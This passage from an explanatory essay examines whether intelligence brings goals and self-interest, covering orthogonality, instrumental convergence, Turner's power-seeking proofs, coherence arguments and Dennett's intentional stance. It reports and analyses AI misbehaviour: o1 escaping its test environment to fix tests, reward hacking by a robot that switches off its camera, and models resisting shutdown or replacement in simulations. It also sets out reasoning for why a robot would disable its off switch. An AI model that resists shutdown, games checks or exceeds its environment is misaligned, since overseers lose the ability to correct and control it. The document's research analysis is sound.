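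The exception for "outside influence" is also large, because training is an outside influence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns about advanced AI, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The page cites a few incidents, including one in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, but it doesn't measure the trend. If the claim is right, it doesn't refute the asymmetry between belief and desire, because the drive would come from training and not from the facts the model learned. But developers couldn't rely on the asymmetry to keep a system free of desires, because the same training can produce both beliefs and desires.

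The paper's argument supports the moderate ability claim, since it implies that getting better at something does not by itself change what a system ultimately wants. It can't support the strong claim without a different definition of intelligence. The paper defines intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires, so a system that understood the world perfectly but wanted nothing would not count as intelligent.

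### How far language models use what they can do

If ability and motivation are separate, a system could have an ability and use it only partly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) looked for this in eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Earlier AI research often measured it by task success, which doesn't distinguish a system that can't do the task from one that doesn't try.

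The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The instructions explained that repeated readings would give a better estimate. There were four main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
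|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower it can from two blocks | Estimating the height of a block |
| Cognitive effort | Use known heights to plan two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Plan the two towers and build them move by move | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Plan and build the two towers with unknown heights | All of the above |

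In the plan-and-execute task, each move had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one. Each update to the model also had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability on its own. They then simulated how well the model would do on the main task if it used those abilities fully. For information gathering, the simulation took the real heights, added errors of the size the model had made when its only job was to estimate a height, and chose the two blocks that then looked tallest. The score compares this result with the model's actual performance and with random choice:

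goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

Each result is an average over many runs. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, so that a random pair totals 16 centimetres on average. If full use of the model's abilities would average 17.8 and the model averages 17.2, its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its abilities allow, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

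Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one.

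Greater ability did not always mean greater goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

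Everitt and colleagues therefore have good evidence that, in the models of early 2025, an ability and its use could vary separately. But they point out that a low score could have another explanation, because developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. In that case, a model that measures each block once may be pursuing a different goal rather than pursuing the given goal weakly.

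A high score doesn't prove that a model has a desire either. The goal of building a tower comes from the prompt. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against treating an objective that a prompt assigns to a role as the model's own. Shkolnikov is right that such a goal did not originate in the model, but the model may have adopted it.

The experiment could not detect a system that was intelligent and wanted nothing. It measures abilities by performance on smaller tasks, so it relies on the models trying reasonably hard at those tasks. A system that never used its abilities on any task would look the same as one that had none.

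### Does intelligence have to come from acting?

Chai and Railton support their view that intelligence develops through action by comparing action to experiments. Anyone who acts on an expectation is running an experiment, because the outcome may show that their picture of the world is wrong. AlphaZero's developers found that the program played better after they removed human input and left it with unfiltered feedback on its own moves, which Chai and Railton take as a sign of a wider pattern. An agent with fixed responses may do well in familiar circumstances, but it has little capacity to adapt to new ones.

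They also count learning from the results of action as part of intelligence, because without it a system's problems might be solved only by chance or by someone manipulating the system. If they are right, agency is part of intelligence as well as a source of it.

AlphaFold is a problem for this claim. It also learned from the difference between expectation and observation, but its observations were protein structures that scientists had already measured, so it could learn from error without acting on anything. Language models are a broader example. Chai and Railton describe most current AI systems as essentially machines for predicting the next piece of text, yet credit them with some ability to generalise to new applications. They could reply that the text came from people who acted and learned from the results. This is true, and it suggests that somebody may have to act for the knowledge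 to exist, but it doesn't follow that every system with the knowledge must act.

Gwern argues that systems allowed to act will outperform those that only answer, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions, so its owner will be tempted to remove the supervisor. Users also usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it, so they will tend to prefer a car that drives them to their destination over a program that gives directions.

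These reasons concern which systems people will build, but Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data learns faster than one that can't. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as it goes can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, a neural network can learn to use most of its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. Gwern counts all such choices as actions, even those that affect nothing outside the computer.

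Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful and runs long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better where acting helps.

The proof shows at most that being able to act is an advantage. A trial that stops early follows a rule, and we needn't suppose that the rule wants anything. If choosing which part of an input to process is enough to make a system an agent, then many ordinary predictors are already agents, and Gwern's original contrast between tools and agents mostly disappears. Gwern also calls learning by trial and error from reward a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after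 learning only to predict text. Gwern's argument gives good reason to expect that the most capable systems will act and may well have goals, but not to conclude that intelligence requires goals.

### Does real desire need a mortal body?

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks what it would take for an AI system to value anything. He distinguishes knowledge from desire by how each responds to error. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold gives up the expectation, while someone who wants a warm room is moved by the cold to light a fire. Kiefer thinks knowledge is fairly easy to build into a digital computer, because almost any physical trace can store information if something can decode it. He thinks desire is much harder to build, because it has to generate action from within the system.

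In Kiefer's view, this requires mortal computation, in which the software lives or dies with the hardware. A digital computer keeps its program separate from the random fluctuations in its transistors, and large fluctuations would destroy the computation, whereas a living body uses its fluctuations to produce behaviour. Kiefer compares life to a fire. People can arrange the wood and supply the spark, but the fire then grows by itself.

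The difference he has in mind is in the physics and not in the mathematical objective. He discusses empowerment, a measure of motivation that does not refer to any particular goal. If A is a system's action, S is the state that results and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the quantity that the system maximises is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

By this measure, a person who is equally likely to choose any of four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room, has 2 bits, while a person in a locked cell has none. A digital program could also seek situations with high empowerment, but Kiefer would deny that it wanted anything, because its own physical fluctuations would not drive its behaviour.

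Someone who defines desire by its role in producing action can object that it shouldn't matter what a system is made of. Kiefer's abstract attributes reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, to a lack of real motivation. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. But the robot's behaviour could equally be explained by a real goal that differs from the one its designers intended.

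Even if Kiefer is right about desire, his argument doesn't show that desire is part of intelligence. He describes current AI models as far more sophisticated in what they know than in what motivates them, which is roughly what the strong ability claim would lead us to expect. His argument also doesn't settle whether these models have goals, which require less than desires do.

### Goals with little intelligence

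Some systems also pursue goals with little intelligence. A bacterium swims towards food, and *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* cites the view that organisms this simple are already minimal agents, because they are distinct from their environment and behave in ways that achieve their goals. This kind of agency requires neither a brain nor consciousness. The sponge larva that Chai and Railton describe has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place to anchor itself on a reef.

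The philosopher Luciano Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" fits the bacterium well, though how well depends on how much one requires of an agent. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes its notion of agency as more minimal than the one Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004.

People can also have a clear goal but little ability to achieve it. In the paper's example, someone has agreed to pick apples but can't reach them and doesn't realise that a nearby ladder would help. The paper also compares a cat, which can act on its desires in many kinds of situation, with AlphaZero, which can act only in a game, where it outplays every human. Having a wide range of goals is therefore different from being good at achieving them.

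These cases don't show that intelligence can exist without goals, but they do show that an observer can't judge how broad a system's goals are from how little it can do. The paper illustrates this with Iron Ore AI, an imaginary machine whose goal is to turn iron ore into pig iron. At first it knows so little that its makers mistake it for a specialised tool. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes and begins to plan how to remove the homes.

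## Does intelligence bring self-interest with it?

Some people expect very intelligent machines to protect themselves because they think self-interest is part of intelligence, so any sufficiently intelligent system will value its survival as an end in itself. Others think a system will protect itself whatever it values, because it can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. Survival would then be an instrumental goal, and the system might have no self-interest at all. Sceptics of both views point out that all the intelligent beings we know of evolved by natural selection, which would give them a strong interest in survival whether or not intelligence contributed.

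### Can a highly intelligent system have any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence includes self-interest or any other particular motive. His orthogonality thesis states that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with these axes, almost every point would represent a possible agent. One such agent is extremely intelligent but wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it values its own survival only as a way to keep counting. Since every agent on the graph has some final goal, the thesis is a version of the moderate ability claim and doesn't settle the strong one.

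By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This narrow meaning protects the thesis from some objections. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example at moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Bostrom claims only that the man could be intelligent, and takes no position on whether he is irrational.

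A harder objection to answer is that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. If so, a system intelligent enough to understand ethics could not spend its existence counting sand while people starved. Hume's theory of action would defeat this objection, because it implies that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Bostrom welcomes that support but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, he suggests, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or could be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. An agent might also plan perfectly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

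A drawback of that last reply is that it implies a superb planner could fail to understand an important subject. Anyone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence will therefore reject the orthogonality thesis. But they would expect very intelligent systems to be good, which is different from being self-interested and could even require self-sacrifice.

Bostrom also accepts that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. Complex goals take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to have them. A bacterium, for example, can't aim to prove a theorem. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't support the view that intelligence contains self-interest, which requires that great intelligence can't exist without a concern for survival.

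Learning may also change how a system understands its goal. A beginner at chess thinks of checkmate as trapping the king, while a grandmaster connects it with thousands of positions. An observer would still describe both players as trying to reach the same kind of final position, though one could argue that a more intelligent system can't have quite the same goal as a simpler one. Even so, the grandmaster's richer idea of checkmate doesn't make her own survival part of the goal.

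The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a very intelligent system any goal they liked. Training a system for a task may also make it more likely to have that task as a goal than to have a random one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calls this a fair concern in *Instrumental Divergence*. Whether actual systems would protect themselves depends on what their goals would lead them to do.

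### Why a coffee-fetching robot might protect itself

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The goals he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

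Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he warned that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. His main example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he explains that the robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own standards it should try hard to prevent anyone from turning it off. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

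The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a simpler example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in 2016. A robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee after a shutdown. The argument needs five premises:

1. The robot has a goal that it has not yet achieved, such as getting coffee to its owner.
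2. The coffee is more likely to arrive if the robot stays on.
3. The robot knows this, and knows of a way to prevent its shutdown.
4. By the robot's own standards, preventing the shutdown gains more than it costs.
5. The robot does whatever best serves its goals.

If all five are true, the robot will try to prevent its shutdown. None of them involves a fear of death or a wish to live, so the robot could protect itself without any self-interest. Bostrom has reservations about Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that filing a tax return helps people with many different aims, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

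Each premise can fail. The coffee may arrive anyway if a second robot can bring it. Bostrom thinks that software able to copy itself might put little value on any particular copy's survival, as long as some copy kept pursuing the same goal. Omohundro still expects such systems to usually preserve themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of another's.

The robot may also know nothing about its off switch. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that chess engines don't resist a reboot because their goal is so narrow, covering one game or perhaps one move. As with AlphaZero, their limited knowledge could explain this equally well. So chess engines are not counterexamples to Omohundro's argument, which is about a robot that understands the world outside the game.

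The robot's goal may also be conditional. Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee unless someone stops it gains nothing by preventing anyone from stopping it. Omohundro doubts that restrictions work, because an intelligent system will treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve. This is a good reason to distrust barriers, but a condition that is part of the goal is not a barrier to it. The practical difficulty is making sure that the system has learned the conditional goal and not a simpler one that produced the same behaviour in training.

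Russell proposes that a robot should aim at whatever people value while remaining uncertain about what that is. Suppose the robot assigns a plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch working, and the owner uses it only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot does better with a working switch. This result depends on the owner's judgement. If she pressed the switch half the time regardless of the plan, the expected value would fall to 2, and the robot would do better to disable it.

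### What Turner and colleagues proved

These examples don't show how common self-protection would be across all possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies that question mathematically. It represents the world as a Markov decision process, with states, available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The paper represents highly intelligent agents as optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible.

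Suppose a robot in a hallway has to choose between switching itself off, going to the kitchen and going to the study. It can later move between the two rooms, but it can't switch itself back on. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy is to end up in the one of these three states with the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the three states.

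| Reward for being off | Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the study | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Study |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Study |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |

Staying on is best for the robot in four of the six arrangements. This is because there are two rooms it could be in and only one way to be off, not because it has any special interest in staying on. With 99 rooms and a different reward for each state, being off would be best in only 1 per cent of the arrangements.

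The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes it best to switch off, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Every arrangement that favours switching off therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so switching off can never be best in most arrangements. Turner and colleagues are counting these rearrangements when they write that something holds for most reward functions.

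They also define power, which they treat as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, V* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one random reward. The kitchen has a power of 2/3 because a robot there can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3.

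Turner and colleagues apply the shutdown result to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going another way. If we ignore the usual score and assign rewards to the game's states in other ways, most assignments make it best not to die immediately.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. They also require symmetries like the one between the off state and the kitchen, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise but had not proved that they would.

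Counting all rearrangements of rewards equally also probably tells us little about real systems. Nobody chooses a reward function by shuffling rewards at random, and a designer could easily write one that gives the highest reward to being switched off. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

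In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper adds that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether the leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

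### Does consistency make a system pursue goals?

Turner and colleagues assume agents that already have rewards to maximise. Omohundro also assumes a goal, since he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish something. But he uses an argument about consistency that some people have taken to show that advanced AI systems will end up pursuing goals.

Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never becoming better off by her own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for its own inconsistencies and remove them until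 it behaves this way.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that arguments of this kind, known as coherence arguments, don't show that a system will pursue goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reconstructs his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. We can construct such a function by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else it could have done. A robot that only twitches maximises its function, although it isn't trying to do anything.

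Turner and colleagues' theorems don't cover the twitching robot's utility function, because they apply to rewards for states of the world, not for actions. Shah adds that such a robot could in principle have detailed knowledge of the world that never affected its movements. If knowledge is enough for intelligence, the robot would be an intelligent system with no goals.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence doesn't logically require goals. But Katja Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah's point doesn't settle the question. As AI Impacts (2021) summarises her view, coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. For example, the woman who travels in circles may simply enjoy travelling, so she has nothing to correct. But if she cares where she ends up,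 her losses give her a reason to settle on a destination.

The strength of this pressure depends on the circumstances. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. The pressure also acts only on a system that already cares about outcomes. An argument that intelligent systems will pursue goals therefore needs a further premise, such as that developers train systems to bring about particular results.

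### How far does instrumental convergence reach?

Gallow grants that an intelligent system will have desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices if we knew nothing about those desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires.

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful for Sia to have from what would be rational for her to pursue. He thinks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take more time than the money is worth to him and might fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also argues that claims about usefulness and claims about rational pursuit may need separate treatment. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is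 something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that the drawbacks would be minor for Sia without assuming something about her desires.

He represents Sia's desires by a function that gives a number to each complete way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. If two acts have different expected consequences, each is better than the other under infinitely many such functions. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind or stockpiling resources would just delay the milk.

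Bostrom gives a contrasting example of a system that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, with each check adding slightly to its confidence. But this assumes, as he notes, that it has nothing better to do with the resources. That condition fails in the milk example, because Sia's desire for speed gives her a reason not to keep gathering resources.

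Since no choice is best for all desires, Gallow asks whether, when Sia has n options, she is more than 1/n likely to choose any one of them. This is a weak test, since one option out of ten would pass with a probability of 11 per cent. He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

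This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown, although both find a tendency to keep options open. They differ partly because they model shutdown differently. Turner and colleagues treat being off as a single state with a single reward. Sia's desires concern whole worlds, and the world can go on in many different ways after she is shut down. If she wants a forest to grow, it might grow just as well whether she is on or off. An agent has less reason to stay on when what it cares about doesn't depend on its own later actions.

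The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author in *Philosophical Studies*, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Someone who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for skipping medical school, because she no longer has the goal it would serve. This is a good defence of people who change their minds, but it is less clear that it covers an agent that still has a goal, foresees that someone is about to change it, and could prevent the change.

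Even an agent that seeks power may be unwilling to sacrifice everything else it values to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. We can infer little from the convergence argument alone about how an agent would weigh power against its other values.

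### Did evolution give us our self-interest?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution, not our intelligence. Boudry makes the same case about self-preservation. Animals that stayed alive generally left more descendants, so natural selection gave animals desires that tend to keep them alive. Exceptions such as the honeybee, which dies when it stings, and the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating, fit this explanation. Until recently, evolved creatures were the only goal-directed agents people knew, so people tend to expect the same desires in machines.

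Pinker offers women as an example of highly intelligent beings who have not become ruthless conquerors. The example is relevant to domination but not to survival, and Boudry concedes in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and resist attempts to change their goals. An evolutionary account of our own self-interest doesn't answer Omohundro either, because his chess robot has no instincts and protects itself only to play chess. The account does remove one reason for expecting self-interest in machines, which is that we have it ourselves.

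The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that something like natural selection is already acting on AI systems. According to Boudry, Hendrycks believes that the race between developers is inadvertently driving this selection, which could make the systems selfish. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friedrich reply that the process is closer to breeding domestic animals, because designers decide which systems will "reproduce" and select for cooperation, friendliness and obedience.

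The comparison with breeding fits better as long as people choose which systems to copy. A wild animal has to survive to reproduce, whereas developers can switch off an AI model and still base its successor on it. They would also be unlikely to choose a model they had caught resisting shutdown. Sheep inherited their fear of predators from wild ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, which strengthens Friedrich and Boudry's case, although language models do learn from text written by people who want to live.

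But breeders can select only for traits they can detect, and other traits may come with those. If customers prefer systems that finish a task despite obstacles, developers may end up selecting for persistence, and a persistent system might treat a person who wants to stop it as another obstacle. Competition could also leave developers little choice but to copy whichever system performs best. Hendrycks's comparison becomes stronger the more this happens.

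Boudry agrees that selection without human supervision would favor self-interest in AI systems. He mentions the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's imaginary "Robotic Park", where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. He thinks such selection is more likely to start with AI systems escaping human control, as domestic animals sometimes do when they go feral, and copying themselves. He expects that anything that survived millions of rounds of this selection would resist being switched off, and he suggests a ban on self-replicating AI.

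### Models that have tried not to be stopped

In simulations, some AI models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down or replacing them. One interpretation is that these models value their own survival. If so, we would expect them to resist even when shutdown would not affect any task and they have been clearly instructed to allow it.

Another reading is that a model resists because it is trying to finish a task, like Russell's coffee robot. It would then have no reason to resist once the task was complete or someone else had taken it over. Ambiguous instructions could also cause the resistance. A model told to complete its work, but not told clearly that a shutdown takes priority, may misjudge what its users want. If so, a clearer instruction should stop it from resisting.

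Boudry prefers to explain such behaviour as role-play. Language models are very good at continuing stories, and he thinks one widely reported scenario was so full of hints that it would have been surprising if the model had not played a machine desperate to survive. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who holds that a model in a story about a rogue AI will produce text that suits the story. If this explanation is right, any self-interest belongs to the character and should disappear when the setting no longer suggests such a character.

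Role-play can still have real effects. Boudry accepts that it can be functionally equivalent to deception, and he advises against giving current agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. If a model played the same self-protective character whatever the setting suggested, the role would be hard to distinguish from a desire, because it would move the model to act.

Boudry also claims that today's language models respond only when someone queries them and are completely indifferent to interruption. This describes a chatbot better than a model that works through a long task and keeps notes on its unfinished plans, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such a model has something left to achieve, which is the first thing the coffee robot needs to have a reason to stay on. That doesn't mean the model knows it could be shut down or would act to prevent it.

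A single episode of resistance can't show which reading is right, because a model could act the same way whether it valued its survival, wanted to finish its task or was playing a part. Researchers would need to change the task, the instructions and the story separately and see which change made the resistance stop.

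## What does it mean to call agency a perspective?

Someone who says that an AI model resisted shutdown because it wanted to finish its task is explaining its behaviour by a goal. According to the perspective claim, this is one way of viewing the model, and an engineer could describe the same events without mentioning goals. Dennett worked out this idea in the most detail, but his emphasis changed. In 1971, he argued that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on how an observer predicts it. In *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although only someone who uses a certain strategy can detect it.

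### How to predict a mouse

The strategy is the intentional stance, which is a procedure for making predictions. Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's brain or training can predict where it will go in four steps:

1. Assume that the mouse is rational, so it will do whatever best serves its goals, given what it believes.
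2. Work out what it ought to believe. It can see both holes, so it believes that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right.
3. Work out what it ought to want. Mice need to eat and to stay alive, so it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.
4. Work out what a rational creature with these beliefs and desires would do. It would go right.

"Ought" has no moral meaning here. Dennett's rule is to ascribe to a system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A guest at a party will know who is talking to her, but probably not the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool may rightly believe that he is in a bar and seems to see a snake. People's basic desires include survival, food, comfort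 and the absence of pain, and they also want whatever they believe will help them get these.

An observer has to work out a creature's beliefs and desires together. If a man is standing under a tree, the observer can infer that he believes it is raining, but only by assuming that he wants to stay dry. If observers could choose both the beliefs and the desires freely, they could make any behaviour look rational. Dennett therefore ties both to what the creature needs to survive, to regularities in its behaviour, and to the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. When a prediction fails, the observer first asks whether the creature missed something or has different priorities before doubting its rationality.

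In another of Dennett's examples, someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar a little further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air, but if it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it, it will take a fifth step. The intentional stance predicts the fifth step because it groups movements by what they achieve.

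An observer who assumes that a system is rational also assumes that it has some ability. If a creature never did anything that suited any goal, the observer would have no basis for ascribing one goal rather than another. So even if agency is a perspective, it is useful only for systems with at least a little competence. The intentional stance lets us predict what the mouse will do, but it doesn't explain what makes the mouse intelligent. Dennett compares the assumption of rationality to a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must eventually repay by explaining how the system acts so sensibly.

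### One chess program, three stances

Suppose a chess program is about to move and its queen is under attack. An observer could use any of the three stances to predict its next move.

| Stance | What the observer uses | What the observer can predict | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the circuits and the laws of physics | The exact move in principle, and the effects of damage | There are far too many variables to calculate |
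| Design | The program's instructions, assuming that the computer works | The exact move, even if it is a blunder | The computer breaks down, or the program is too complex to follow |
| Intentional | The position, the rules and the goal of winning | A few good moves, probably ones that save the queen | The program plays badly, or no move is clearly best |

Dennett explains that an observer who wanted to predict the move from the physical stance would have to trace the effects of the input energy through the whole machine until it printed a response. People seldom try this with a computer unless something obvious has gone wrong, such as a flood or a missing plug. But only the physical stance can predict a malfunction.

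An observer using the design stance needs less information because they can ignore what the parts are made of. They can treat the program as strategy generators and consequence testers, or at a lower level as transistors and switches. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An observer could find out the program's move by running a second copy, but another machine would then be doing the design-stance calculation.

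From the intentional stance, the observer looks for good moves. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) estimates that this can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, that leaves three. If those three are equally likely, a guess among them has a one in three chance of being right, compared with one in thirty for a random guess among all the legal moves. The same reasoning works against another program or a human opponent, whereas an observer using the design stance has to start again with each new program.

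The intentional stance gives wrong predictions when the program plays badly. Suppose the program looks only four moves ahead and its opponent sets a trap that closes on the fifth. An observer who assumes good play will expect the program to avoid the trap, but it will fall in. The observer could then say that the program doesn't know about the fifth move. As such corrections accumulate, intentional predictions become harder to make, and Dennett thinks the observer will eventually drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance.

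### A stone, a lectern and a thermostat

Suppose someone on a cliff 20 metres high throws a stone horizontally at 10 metres per second. An observer who says that the stone wants to reach the ground will correctly predict that it goes down, but not where it lands. A stone that only wanted to get down would do best to drop straight to the foot of the cliff. If we ignore air resistance, the stone's height in metres when it is x metres out from the cliff is

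height = 20 − 0.049x²

The stone therefore follows a parabola and lands about 20 metres from the cliff after about two seconds. We could add that the stone wants to keep its sideways speed and accelerate downwards at a certain rate, but we would have to learn these desires from physics.

Lightning is a less clear case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. He said that to protect an underground water pump, you should make a better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice is useful, though nobody thinks lightning has beliefs about paths. Dennett concludes that the intentional strategy can work a little even for the wrong reasons.

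Dennett uses a lectern to test whether the strategy excludes anything. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. We could equally have said that it longs to leave but believes the door is locked. If someone pushes the lectern away, it does nothing to stay, and we have to invent new desires to explain this.

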